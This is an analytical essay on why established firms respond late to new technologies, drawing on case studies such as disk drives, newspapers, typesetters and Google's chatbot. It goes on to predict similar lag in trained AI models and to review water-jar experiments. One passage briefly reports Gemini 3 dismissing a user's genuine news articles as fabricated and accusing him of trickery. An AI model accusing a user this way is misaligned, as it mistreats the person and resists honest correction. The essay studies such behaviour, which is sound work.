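| Firms that stayed out | 18,000 | 3,000 |

The firms that stayed out appear to have given up sales, but not necessarily profits. Selling another 15,000 drives might not have covered the cost of entering, and each firm would have sold fewer if all of them had entered. If staying out was a mistake, inexperience is a more likely cause than old habits, because these firms had less sales experience than the ones that entered.

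This is evidence against a simple version of adaptation lag, in which the firms with the most practice in the old business are the slowest to leave it. King and Tucci conclude that managers recognised the value of their firms' experience and acted on it. That conclusion goes further than their data, because they acknowledge that they could observe what firms did but not what managers thought. A successful firm that routinely launched every new drive size would have produced the same result.

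King and Tucci's findings can still be reconciled with Christensen's. He and Bower studied a handful of leading firms, and King and Tucci accept that inertia may outweigh the benefits of experience for the very top firms. They tested whether the five leading firms in each generation were slower to enter and found no significant evidence that they were, but a test on so few firms could easily miss a real difference.

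The results are harder to reconcile with Igami's. If fear of cannibalisation held incumbents back, those with the largest sales to lose should have been the most reluctant, yet firms with more sales experience were more likely to enter. Large sellers may have been able to launch more cheaply, or may have had more to lose if rivals entered first. All incumbents may also have been slower than entrants, with the experienced ones less slow than the rest. Igami's model cannot be used to test these possibilities, because it assumes that all incumbents still making only the old drive sell the same amount.

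### Later models and the assumption about beliefs

Economists have since applied similar methods to other questions. Igami and Nathan Yang studied hamburger chains in Canada from 1970 to 2005. A new restaurant can take customers from a chain's existing ones but also keep a rival out of the area. The study found that this trade-off was important even without a new technology. Igami and Uetake (2020) returned to disk drives in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* to study how mergers affect innovation, rather than why incumbents respond late. They covered the years 1996 to 2016, when a dozen makers merged into three.

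*Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical study in *Management Science*, models an entrant that chooses when to enter. By entering early or holding back, the entrant can make the incumbent respond later or not at all. An incumbent's delay may therefore be partly a response to its rival's strategy. Igami's model leaves out this possibility because each potential entrant appears in a fixed year.

*Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025), which develops new statistical methods, still assumes that firms predict one another correctly when it extends those methods to competing firms. That assumption can be wrong. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of this kind of research, describes evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs about its competitor and that assuming otherwise distorted the estimates.

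The disk-drive reports may allow a similar check. Each record came with about half a page of notes on the firm, including its main actions that year and the reasons for them. Igami converted some of this information, such as the firm's region and type of business, into numbers. Researchers could also use the notes to compare what incumbents and entrants expected of the 3.5-inch drive before its success was clear.

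## How often incumbents fail, and what separates those that adapt

Researchers mostly write about firms like Polaroid and Kodak because those firms got into trouble. Such cases alone cannot show how often incumbents fail, and they can easily mislead researchers about why. Suppose 200 incumbents face a new technology, 40 of them fail, and 30 of those 40 had outdated routines. A researcher who looks only at the failures will probably conclude that outdated routines are a leading cause. But if 120 of the 160 survivors also had outdated routines, then three-quarters of each group had them, and the routines made no difference to a firm's chances of survival.

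Studying only successes causes the same problem. In *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation*, Jeffrey Macher and Barak Richman chose Motorola, IBM and Kodak as "success stories" because each had responded to a new technology by creating a new organisation, such as an internal venture or a joint venture. They warned that three cases could not support far-reaching conclusions. Kodak went bankrupt eight years later and is now more often cited as a failure.

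### Experts' verdicts on 77 cases

The 77 examples in King and Baatartogtokh's survey for MIT Sloan Management Review range from department stores to email. They come from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. King and Baatartogtokh chose four elements they considered central to Christensen's theory and asked 79 experts, including historians and business professors, about them.

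| Element | Cases | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| The improvements went beyond what customers could use | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The last row is low mainly because so few cases had the second element, which Christensen calls overshoot. Even so, if the theory is right, the four elements should tend to occur together. If they were unrelated, about 4.5 of the 77 cases would have all four by chance, not many fewer than the seven that did.

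Incumbents did not flounder in 29 cases. Mail-order catalogues and department stores, for example, existed side by side. Christensen and Raynor had chosen the examples to show incumbents in trouble, so probably fewer than 62% of all incumbents that face a new technology flounder. Floundering is also a loose standard, since the interviewers explained it as losing significant market share, which a firm can survive.

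The economist Joshua Gans objected to several of these choices in a Digitopoly blog post, *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He argued that the theory applies only to firms that are serving their customers well, so the 24 cases without steady improvement should not count against it. He called overshoot a sideshow, because a firm can give its customers exactly what they want and still lose to an entrant. He also wanted a stricter test of failure, and proposed counting how many of the 53 remaining cases ended with a blow from which the firm did not recover. That number can't be worked out from the four totals. Even by the looser standard of failure, the totals allow anything from 24 to 48 of the 53.

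Baatartogtokh replied under the post that overshoot is essential because it explains why incumbents neglect the customers whom entrants then win. He added that testing the theory on examples picked by its own supporters was extraordinarily favourable to it.

*Debating Disruptive Innovation*, by Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman, continued the argument in a later issue of the journal. Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. The number of experts is a real weakness. Unless many of them judged several cases each, most cases had only one opinion, and King and Baatartogtokh's rule of siding with the theory when experts disagreed rarely mattered.

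The wording of the overshoot question may also have lowered the count. Experts were asked whether products had improved faster than "most customers" could absorb. In Christensen's account, an entrant needs only some overserved customers at the bottom of the market, so an expert could truthfully answer no about a case that fits his theory.

King was not neutral either. He had been publishing tests critical of the theory since 1999, according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*. As a precaution, though, the interviewers did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation.

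### Incumbents that could not respond

In 30 cases, the experts thought incumbents could not have responded, which is the most useful result for explaining why incumbents respond late. The experts were asked whether firms had been able to make "a simpler, lower cost, but profitable product" for people who were not yet customers, and whether laws or contracts stood in the way. An incumbent could therefore count as unable because it lacked the skill, the permission or any prospect of profit, and in each case it had no profitable option.

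American law schools could not move far into online teaching because the American Bar Association limits how many hours an accredited school can teach online. Executives of national postal services had little control over prices or labour practices and no particular skill in software, so they were unlikely to beat AOL at email. Timber companies' knowledge of forests and sawmills was of little use in making plastics.

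If the experts are right, better forecasts and updated routines would not have saved these businesses, and accounts that blame their managers are wrong in about two out of five cases. That share applies only to this collection, because Christensen and Raynor were looking for incumbents that could have responded and did not. A random sample might contain more firms that could not have been saved.

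The other 47 cases are not all examples of adaptation lag, since a firm that can respond may have good reasons not to. The experts described both lag and reasoned choices. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed a rival's boxed beef because they had once failed with frozen beef, but that lesson no longer applied. According to a historian of the industry, they later realised how badly they had misjudged the product. An expert on disk drives, by contrast, thought that managers on average chose correctly, and that weaker firms tended to take what profit they could from a declining market.

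King and Baatartogtokh also suggest that incumbents often lose simply because entrants outnumber them. They see this pattern in at least 30% of the cases, including fast-food chains after the war and early internet businesses. Suppose five incumbents and 95 entrants each try a different way of running a new kind of business, and only one will succeed. If each has the same chance, an entrant will win 95 times out of 100. A historian who compares the winner with the five incumbents it displaced may blame their rigid habits, even though they chose as well as anyone else.

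### Who introduces radical products

Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, began with successful new products and found out who had sold each one first. Their sample covered 49 categories of consumer durables and office products, each with sales of more than a million units in 1994. They searched books and old periodicals and found 93 significant innovations since 1850, of which 64 had reliable enough records. Three experts scored each for how new its technology was and how much more it offered customers than the product before it. Fifty-three scored high enough on both to count as radical.

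Chandy and Tellis counted a firm as an incumbent if it made or sold the previous generation of product. Incumbents introduced 47% of the radical innovations, so they were about as likely as outsiders to be first. That share changed a lot over time. The product counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| First seller | Before the Second World War | After it |
|---|---|---|
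| Incumbent | 8 (27%) | 17 (74%) |
| Outsider | 22 (73%) | 6 (26%) |

A change this large would rarely arise by chance, but the sample is small. If three of the post-war products were wrongly attributed to incumbents, the incumbents' share would fall from 74% to 61%. At least one entry looks doubtful, since it has Sony selling a digital camera in 1983, three years before Canon sold what Vinokurova and Kapoor call the first electronic still camera.

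Chandy and Tellis offer two tentative reasons for the change. Research became more expensive, which favoured firms with money and laboratories. Many large companies also split into self-governing divisions after the war, so a division with no stake in the old product could develop its replacement. The Japanese watchmaker Seiko sold the first analogue quartz watch in 1969 after having two of its divisions compete over the design. A more mundane explanation is that most of the later products were electronic, and companies such as Sony, Philips and Sharp sold so many kinds of electronics that they were often already incumbents in the market where the next new product appeared.

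The study is good evidence against the belief that incumbents hardly ever introduce radical products. It is much weaker evidence of how many incumbents adapt, because one incumbent that moves first counts as a success for incumbents even if many others move late or never. Seiko's quartz watch counts as such a success, although one of the leading Swiss makers of mechanical watches, also an incumbent, brought out quartz watches only after its position had weakened.

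Being first is also a poor measure of success. MITS sold the first desktop computer in 1975 and Osborne the first portable one in 1981, and both companies were gone within a few years. The sample contains only categories that were selling well in 1994, so it leaves out radical products that sold poorly. If incumbents launched more of those than outsiders did, including them would make the incumbents' record look worse.

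Chandy and Tellis point out that large firms never made up more than a quarter of one per cent of American manufacturers, yet introduced 42% of the radical products. The comparison is not very informative, because most manufacturers never tried to make a typewriter or a camera. A fair comparison would require knowing how many incumbents and how many outsiders tried to develop each product, which nobody has counted.

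### Newspapers that spent money and kept their habits

Comparing firms within one industry shows more clearly what separates those that adapt. Clark Gilbert, a management researcher (not the economist who modelled pre-emption), studied how American newspapers responded to the internet. According to his account in the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, the work took two and a half years and included field research at 18 newspaper companies, 71 interviews and a statistical study of the 100 largest metropolitan papers.

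His 2005 paper follows eight newspapers through interviews, documents and direct observation. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Unbundling the structure of inertia*, it distinguishes resource rigidity, a failure to put money into the new business, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how the organisation uses that money.

At first the newspapers invested little online because the business looked small and unprofitable. Once managers saw the internet as an imminent threat, they invested more. But the same fear led the newspapers to have senior managers make the decisions, to experiment less and to rely on what they already had, so they ran their websites like print newspapers even as they spent more and more on them.

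The larger study found signs of the same habit. When Gilbert's team interviewed online managers in the autumn of 2000, 54% called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat. Yet about half the sites took more than 75% of their content directly from the printed paper.

Only one of the eight newspapers responded successfully. It took outside advice and set up its online business as a separate organisation, whose staff could treat the internet as an opportunity while the parent still saw it as a threat. A later case study of one newspaper, *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* (2006), also concluded that the two views can coexist if the firm keeps the two units separate.

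Among the larger group, sites with their own organisation, separate from print, scored more than twice as high for innovation as sites run by the print organisation. They also had nearly four million more page views a month, after allowing for the size of the market, the number of online staff, local internet use and the launch date. But even separate sites were less innovative when their managers kept worrying about the effect on print.

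This is fairly strong evidence of adaptation lag. A newspaper that was waiting for a good reason to invest had one by 2000, and it did invest, but its staff kept working the same way. Fear of cannibalisation cannot easily explain this, because the new business served different customers. Gilbert compared each paper's 25 largest print advertisers with its 25 largest online ones and found seven matches out of a possible 200.

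Putting print articles online may still have been sensible, because they were already written and cost almost nothing to republish, while original material was expensive to produce and online advertising sold for little. Better-run newspapers may also have been more willing to set up separate sites, in which case good management would explain both the separation and the innovation.

The American Press Institute reports a stronger claim from Gilbert's later work with Christensen, that only 9% of disrupted organisations recover and that all of those had created a separate digital unit. This claim has the same selection problem. Suppose 9 of 100 organisations recover, all with separate units, but 60 of the 91 that don't recover had such units too. Then 13% of the organisations with separate units would have recovered, compared with none of those without, but most organisations with a separate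 unit would still have failed to recover.

Later research supports only part of Gilbert's account. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, repeated the study with book retailers and telecommunications companies. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, fear of loss led companies to commit money only when managers felt moderately in control of the outcome. The prospect of a gain could also lead them to do so, provided that managers felt in control. Like Gilbert, König and colleagues found that separate ventures experiment more.

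The thesis *Organizational Strategic Decision Processes in Disrupted Markets* surveyed publishers of American daily newspapers about mobile devices and found no link between whether they saw a disruption and how they made decisions. Most of the publishers did not regard mobile devices as a threat, so the survey had few who felt threatened to compare with the rest. The result is therefore weak evidence against Gilbert's finding that threat concentrates authority, though it appears to contradict it.

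Even the most innovative newspaper site may not have been able to replace the advertising revenue that print was about to lose. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2020, the Pew Research Center estimates. Gilbert measured innovation and readership before most of that decline. Many papers probably had outdated routines and also lacked any option that would have kept them as profitable as before.

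### Typesetters with worse machines and better fonts

Incumbents can also adapt badly and survive. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, studied the typesetter industry from 1886 to 1990 using statistics and interviews. Typesetters here are machines that set text for printing. Early ones cast lines of letters in hot metal. Later generations photographed the letters, then drew them on a cathode-ray tube, and finally drew them with a laser. Each change made much of the incumbents' technical knowledge obsolete.

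Managers and engineers told Tripsas that incumbents had invested at least as much as entrants in each new generation. Wu and colleagues, discussing the study, note that the incumbents' machines still performed worse than the entrants' all three times.

At least one early design looks like a case of adaptation lag. Intertype's first photographic typesetter kept much of the mechanism of its hot-metal machine, with a camera in place of the pot of molten metal. An outsider had no reason to build it that way. Wu and colleagues' model could explain a slower machine only if its design made better use of the incumbents' existing assets.

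Tripsas argues that an incumbent's commercial success depends on its investment, its technical skill and its specialised complementary assets. For typesetter makers, the most important of these assets were their fonts. In *How Firms Adapt To Technology*, an interview in the university magazine Convergence, Tripsas says that rivals found large font libraries hard to copy, and that these libraries gave incumbents time to learn the new technology.

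Suppose an entrant's machine would save a printing firm $10,000 over its life, but the firm would lose $15,000 in profit from clients who want typefaces that only the incumbent supplies. The firm will buy the incumbent's slower machine. If the entrant could offer the same typefaces, the incumbent would lose the sale, even though its engineers and their habits would be the same.

Mergenthaler Linotype's fonts outlasted several generations of typesetting machines. When the software company Adobe developed desktop publishing, it licensed typefaces from Mergenthaler Linotype, some of which dated from the nineteenth century. Other assets can lose value even when a firm's technical knowledge remains useful. Cable and satellite television, for instance, weakened the broadcast networks' hold on viewers without making the networks' knowledge of programmes obsolete.

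Counts of failed incumbents therefore cannot measure how common adaptation lag is, because survival also depends on assets such as fonts, brands or sales networks. These assets keep some slow firms in business, and some firms that respond promptly fail for lack of them.

### Google and the chatbot

Google's response to generative AI is a recent case with a different outcome from Kodak's. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design most large language models rely on. By 2021 the company had a chatbot called LaMDA, which it demonstrated but did not release. Two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public version. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, and that the two left to start their own company.

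OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used a transformer, on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

Google had several sound reasons to wait. Its executives told staff in December 2022 that a mistake could damage the company's reputation far more than a start-up's, according to CNBC. A chatbot that answers a question directly also leaves less room for advertisements, and search and related advertising brought Alphabet, Google's parent company, about $162 billion in 2022, or 57% of its revenue. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

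The fear for Google's reputation proved justified. An advertisement for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day. In 2024 some of Google's AI summaries of search results included advice to put glue on pizza.

Google's delay looks more like a reasoned choice than a result of outdated routines. Google had the knowledge it needed, and it acted once the evidence changed, opening Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had long worked separately. A firm held back by fixed routines would probably have taken longer to do either.

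Google's judgment of the product still shows signs of lag. A search engine has to be reliable, but many people wanted a chatbot to draft letters or code, which they could check themselves. Judging a chatbot by the standards of search resembles Polaroid's habit of judging digital pictures against film. Google may also have underestimated the chance of a rival entering the market, even though Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and OpenAI had shown a capable language model, GPT-3, in 2020. Google's executives gave many of their reasons for waiting only after ChatGPT succeeded, when they had to explain the delay.

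Google needed about two more years to catch up. Its early chatbots were widely considered weaker than OpenAI's, but in March 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of a popular public ranking. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first overall, though only selected users could try the model at the time (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November 2026, the firm ranked the newer Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

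Complementary assets help explain Google's recovery. It designed its own AI chips, could put new features in front of people who already used its search engine and phones, and had enough advertising income to pay for years of work. Like the typesetter makers' fonts, these assets gave it time while its products were behind. Unlike the typesetter makers, Google later built products about as good as its rivals', which suggests that outdated routines did not do lasting harm to its engineering.

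Google's recovery is also evidence against the idea that it had no profitable option. Its search revenue kept growing after ChatGPT appeared, reaching about $198 billion in 2024. But generative AI is far more expensive to develop and run than search. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that spending on data centres and equipment had pushed Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after investment, below zero. Google has caught up technically, but it may be years before anyone knows whether generative AI will be as profitable for it as search was.

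## What the company cases predict for trained AI systems

A company's routines come from what worked in the past, and so does a trained AI model's behaviour. If the two are similar enough, how the engineers at Kasper and the managers at Polaroid responded to new technology is some guide to what a model will do when its task changes.

### How training fixes behaviour

Today's language models are neural networks, programs that turn inputs into outputs using huge numbers of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, illustrates this with a network learning to play the video game Pong. Suppose it plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. A simple training method makes all 2,400 decisions in the winning games more likely and the other 17,600 less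 likely, whether or not each one mattered. Good decisions are more common in winning games, so the network improves over many thousands of games.

Companies may learn in a similar way. In 1963 Richard Cyert and James March wrote that a firm tends to reuse any decision rule that has led to a good result. *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences* (Csaszar and Steinberger, 2022) treats this as reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. A rule can become established this way without anyone knowing why it worked.

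Developers usually freeze a model's weights once training ends, so using the model does not change them. The model still responds to the text it receives, including instructions and examples.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of a model's training and those of its use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Imagine a shop that trains a model to approve or refuse refund requests:

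- In covariate shift, the requests change but the right answer to any given request does not. Customers might start writing in Portuguese.
- In label shift, the balance of right answers changes. Fraud might become more common after Christmas, although fraudulent requests look the same as before.
- In concept shift, the same request now needs a different answer. If criminals steal a list of order numbers, a valid number no longer shows that the customer is genuine.

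Language models face covariate shift all the time, because the way people write to them varies with time, place and group, according to *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). Concept shift is harder to notice because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, inputs can look familiar even when the conditions behind them are not.

A model can also cause the shift. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how people adapt to AI systems. Job applicants, for instance, may rewrite their CVs to suit screening software. Other AI systems adapt too, much as an incumbent's rivals respond to its moves.

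### Published comparisons of firms and AI

Csaszar and Steinberger see organisations as a type of artificial intelligence. They cite more than 100 works that rely on ideas from AI to study organisations. March, for example, based his distinction between exploring new options and exploiting known ones on research into genetic algorithms, which are programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions.

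This history makes the resemblance between firms and AI less informative than it looks. If scholars based their theories of firms on AI programs, those theories will make firms look like AI whether or not the two are alike. Csaszar and Steinberger add that most of the borrowing came from early programs that searched for solutions step by step, not from neural networks.

Branwen is more interested in what corrects mistaken learning. A company judges its work by quick internal measures, such as daily users, but eventually it has to make a profit or go bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a reliable but slow test, and it doesn't show which of the company's many decisions was at fault. Branwen finds the same pairing of quick measure and slow test in an experiment in which 30 AI agents learned a team video game. Each agent learned quickly from the points it scored, although it could score well and still lose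 the match. A slower process compared the agents by matches won and replaced weak ones with altered copies of better ones.

The company cases suggest that a lag in adapting can last until the slow test arrives. A frozen model may never face such a test unless its developers keep checking its results and act on them.

According to Branwen's essay, a successful company, unlike a bacterium, cannot reliably create another company like itself, so bankruptcies do little to spread good practice. This is a reason to doubt the comparison between a firm's routines and genes in *From Firms to Computation* (2025). Developers, however, can copy a model exactly, so selection could improve models faster than it improves companies, provided that developers select for success in the new conditions.

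Other writers distrust such analogies. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that corporations are a poor guide to superintelligent AI, partly because people in a company work toward different goals and partly because a company cannot rewrite the human minds that do most of its thinking. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls the evolution of human abilities a bad analogy for AI training because its results had causes specific to evolution. Neither discusses adaptation lag, but the same caution applies to it, since a prediction carries over from companies to models only if the cause of the company's lag also exists in the model.

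### Six predictions

The predictions in this table are inferences from the company cases. Only the fourth, about systems that state a change but act as before, has a close counterpart in the published comparisons.

| Prediction | Company case | The prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated training does most harm when familiar parts relate in a new way, and less when the novelty is obvious | Kasper's gap mechanism | Obvious novelty does as much harm or more |
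| A model attributes evidence of its errors to causes that were common in training | Kasper's answers to complaints | Its explanations change as the causes change |
| Given more time or attempts, it does more of what it did before | Newspapers' websites | It uses the extra effort to try something else |
| It can state correctly that conditions have changed and still act as before | Polaroid's plans for prints | Correct statements lead to correct actions |
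| The longer the old method succeeded, the deeper the lag | Polaroid's decades of film profits | More training on the old task makes no difference, or helps |
| Reasoned delay ends when information or incentives change, and lag does not | Seagate's small drives, compared with newspapers' websites | Every delay ends once the model has accurate information and a reason to change |

To test these predictions, researchers need a comparison like Henderson's between incumbents and entrants. They could train one model on the old version of a task, then give the new version to both that model and a similar one that has never seen the old version. Any extra errors by the model trained on the old version would measure the lag. If both models fail, the new version may be too hard for them, which resembles the case of a firm with no profitable option.

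### Changes that look familiar

In the refund example, the stolen order numbers should cause more extra errors than the requests in Portuguese, which at least look different. Every part of a request with a stolen number still looks normal, and the only change is that a valid number no longer indicates an honest customer.

However, noticing a change helps a company because its staff can then learn what they need. A frozen model might detect that a request is unusual and still lack the knowledge to handle it. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that a language model's performance can drop abruptly when it is given text in a different language or highly specialised jargon. The claim that obvious changes do less harm is therefore less certain than the claim that hidden changes do a lot of harm.

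Suppose the shop's bank reports that many refunds went to criminals who gave valid order numbers. A model with a lag might attribute the report to clerical errors, if those explained most such reports in its training. Blaming a common cause is usually sensible, so a fair test needs evidence that fits the new cause much better than the old one.

A well-known example involved Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. Karpathy showed it news articles and images, but its replies called them fabricated and accused him of trickery, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date once it could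 look up current information.

This resembles Kasper's habit of blaming its customers, but the suspicion had some basis. People send fake articles to language models, and a model without internet access has few ways to check them. The model quickly changed its answer after a search, which suggests that it had lacked a reliable source, a milder problem than ignoring all evidence.

### More effort, and knowledge without action

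When newspapers felt threatened, they spent more on their websites but kept running them like printed papers. Similarly, a model that handles refunds might respond to a warning about rising fraud by checking each order number three times instead of looking for other signs of fraud. Researchers could test this by showing a model that its old method has failed, making an alternative available, and counting how many of its extra attempts still use the old method. At the newspapers, fear also led senior managers to take over decisions. A single model has no such managers, so for models this prediction rests on habit alone.

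Polaroid commissioned a report that described prints as optional, then kept planning for a future in which prints were widespread. Similarly, a model might correctly describe the theft of the order numbers and still approve requests that include an order number. Researchers would have to score the description and the decision separately, and check that the model can apply the new rule when nothing prompts the old one.

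Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, reports something similar in simulated companies. Language models played the staff of a small technology firm and took it through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, departments wrote memos, critics attacked them and a board chose the firm's next business. A judge, also a language model, then scored the decision, using real history for the first six periods. In all 24 historical decisions across four runs, the judge rated the firm's recognition of the coming change above its choice of business, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In one run, for example, a 1996 memo suggested ranking web pages by what people clicked on, but the board chose to build a system for exchanging business documents and dropped the ranking project in 1998.

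The results are strikingly consistent, but they are weak evidence of lag. The same model played both the firm and the judge, and the judge had information about how history turned out. The later runs probably had access to records of the first. Recognising a trend may also be easier than choosing a business, which would produce a gap between the two without any lag. The boards chose businesses close to what the firm already owned, which can be a sound policy when the rules limit a firm's first product to what fewer than twenty people could build. The models may also have imitated companies described in their training data, in which case the result partly reflects the business literature.

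### Past success and new incentives

The evidence from companies is mixed on whether success makes them slower to adapt. Polaroid's beliefs about film came from decades of profit, but King and Tucci found that disk-drive makers with more sales experience were more likely to enter new markets.

Whether a machine is likely to show the effect depends on how it learns. If a system judges a method by its success rate over all past cases, then after 1,000 successes in a row it takes 1,000 failures to bring the rate down to half, and after 10,000 successes it takes 10,000. If the system instead gives recent cases much more weight, the length of the earlier success hardly matters. Neural networks may not learn in either of these ways, so only an experiment can determine whether they show the effect.

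The variety of the training probably matters as well as the amount. Branwen describes a network learning a maze in which the reward occasionally switches sides. A network with a memory can learn to switch sides after a few failures, without further changes to its weights. If the reward had always been on the left, training would not have reinforced this behavior. Researchers should therefore vary the amount of training on the old task while keeping its variety the same.

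Varied training has limits too. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning researchers largely overlook robustness to a future that differs in kind from anything known. A network trained to change sides in a maze may be no better prepared for a change its developers didn't anticipate.

The contrast between lag and reasoned delay is partly a matter of definition, because a delay that ends as soon as there is a reason to end it does not count as lag. But the claim that some models keep delaying even after they have clear information and new incentives could turn out to be false.

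The refund model shows how to look for such delays. Suppose 60% of requests with a valid order number are now fraudulent. Paying a fraudulent request costs the shop $50, and refusing an honest customer costs it $100 in lost business. Approving a request then costs $30 on average (0.6 × 50), and refusing one costs $40 (0.4 × 100), so the model should keep approving even though most requests are fraudulent. If paying a fraudulent request costs $200 instead, approving costs $120 on average and refusing still costs $40. A model that weighs the costs would now refuse, while one that approves out of habit would keep approving, even with all the figures in its instructions.

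Researchers should change the costs and the news about fraud separately, because a model, like a firm, can calculate correctly from an old estimate.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A model has no existing profits to protect, so fear of cannibalising them cannot explain why it is slow to change. This weakens the prediction that a model will state a change but still act as before, because Polaroid's managers had film profits as a reason to hold back. Reasoned delay should also be less common in models than in companies, although a model may still have good reasons to wait, as the refund example shows. The company that runs the model does have profits, and may delay replacing it to save money.

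Unlike a company's staff, who can learn every day, a model with frozen weights cannot learn between updates. This weakens the prediction about past success, at least as a forecast of how long a lag will last. Without outside help, a frozen model's outdated habit could last until the next update, however long the old method had succeeded.

Developers partly work around this by changing the software around the model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) reports that some AI agents revise that software because retraining after every session costs far too much. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that an agent with frozen weights and an external memory could learn from feedback on its work.

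Stored lessons can become routines. In three of Ghosh's four runs, the simulated firm's memory held lessons about markets and technology, and the firm changed its business in every period. In the other run, the memory held only lessons about how to test ideas. The firm changed its business at three of eight opportunities and spent fifty simulated years on pilot projects without building a product. This firm also had an unusually strict critic, so its memory may not explain the difference.

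*Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes storing an organisation's best practices as instructions for AI agents. It acknowledges a related danger, described by March, of becoming ever more efficient at an inferior practice. As one safeguard, agents fall back on general reasoning when no stored instruction exists. This would probably not help after conditions change, because the outdated instruction would still be there.

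A shop can tell its model in the prompt that criminals have the order numbers, whereas nobody told Kasper's engineers that the gap now mattered. This weakens the predictions about hidden changes and about blaming familiar causes, but only when someone has noticed the change and can describe it. It does not weaken the prediction about stating a change and acting as before, because that prediction concerns what a model does once it has the information.

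Developers can also retrain or replace a model, which further weakens the prediction about past success and makes all six predictions less important in practice. Retraining has its own risks, since fine-tuning a model on a few recent interactions can damage its general abilities. Copying is also risky, because a thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same mistake, with no rival among them to reveal it. Canon saw what Kasper missed partly because it was a different company with different engineers.

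Finally, a company contains people with conflicting interests. At Polaroid, those who believed in digital cameras did not control the budget. In a single model, the same weights produce both the forecast and the decision. This difference weakens the prediction that a model will know something without acting on it. It also weakens the prediction about extra effort, because in a company, departments defending their own budgets can keep old methods going, and a single model has no such departments.

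Both predictions may fit teams of AI agents better than single models. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared 90 simulated consultancies made up of AI agents. Those that mixed two types of agent never achieved the best available combinations of business results and ethical conduct. This suggests that a team's behaviour depends on how its members differ, as a company's does, although the study was not about changing conditions.

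## Experiments on people and AI systems after a task changes

In an experiment, researchers can change a task without changing the rewards, so participants who carry on as before cannot be doing so to protect old profits. Researchers can also compare people or machines that learned the old version of the task with others that did not. They can rarely do either when they study company histories.

Different failures can look alike after a task changes. Suppose a courier delivers to the same office every day, and the office moves across town. A courier who still drives to the old address is pursuing an old goal. One who drives to the new address by way of the old one is using an old method. One who tries and fails to memorise the new route is unable to learn. Telling couriers about the move might be enough to correct an old goal, but it would not help one who cannot learn.

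### A practised way of measuring water

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiments on sticking with old methods in 1942. People had to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units.

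Five problems had this solution. The next had jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The long method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is simpler. Two problems later, the jars held 28, 76 and 3, and the target was 25. The long method gives 42 for this problem, and only 28 − 3 works.

Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, give the 1942 results for 79 college students who had all used a long method on the last two practice problems, where other solutions were possible. On the first two problems with a short cut, 82% of answers used the long method. Then 56% of the students failed the problem that the long method cannot solve. Even after that problem, 64% of answers to the next two problems used the long method again. The sample leaves out people who had already found another method during practice.

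The effect was weaker half a century later. Among 54 students tested under the same condition in the 1990s, the three figures were 56%, 14% and 23%. Luchins and Luchins suggest several possible reasons, namely that more of these students were studying technical subjects, that schools had come to rely less on drill, and that some students may have read about the problems.

Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reasonably objected to the design because a practised person can carry out the long method in a few seconds, and looking for a short cut might take longer. Using the long method where it still works may therefore be sensible. Failing the problem that the long method cannot solve is better evidence of lag, because persisting with it there gains nothing.

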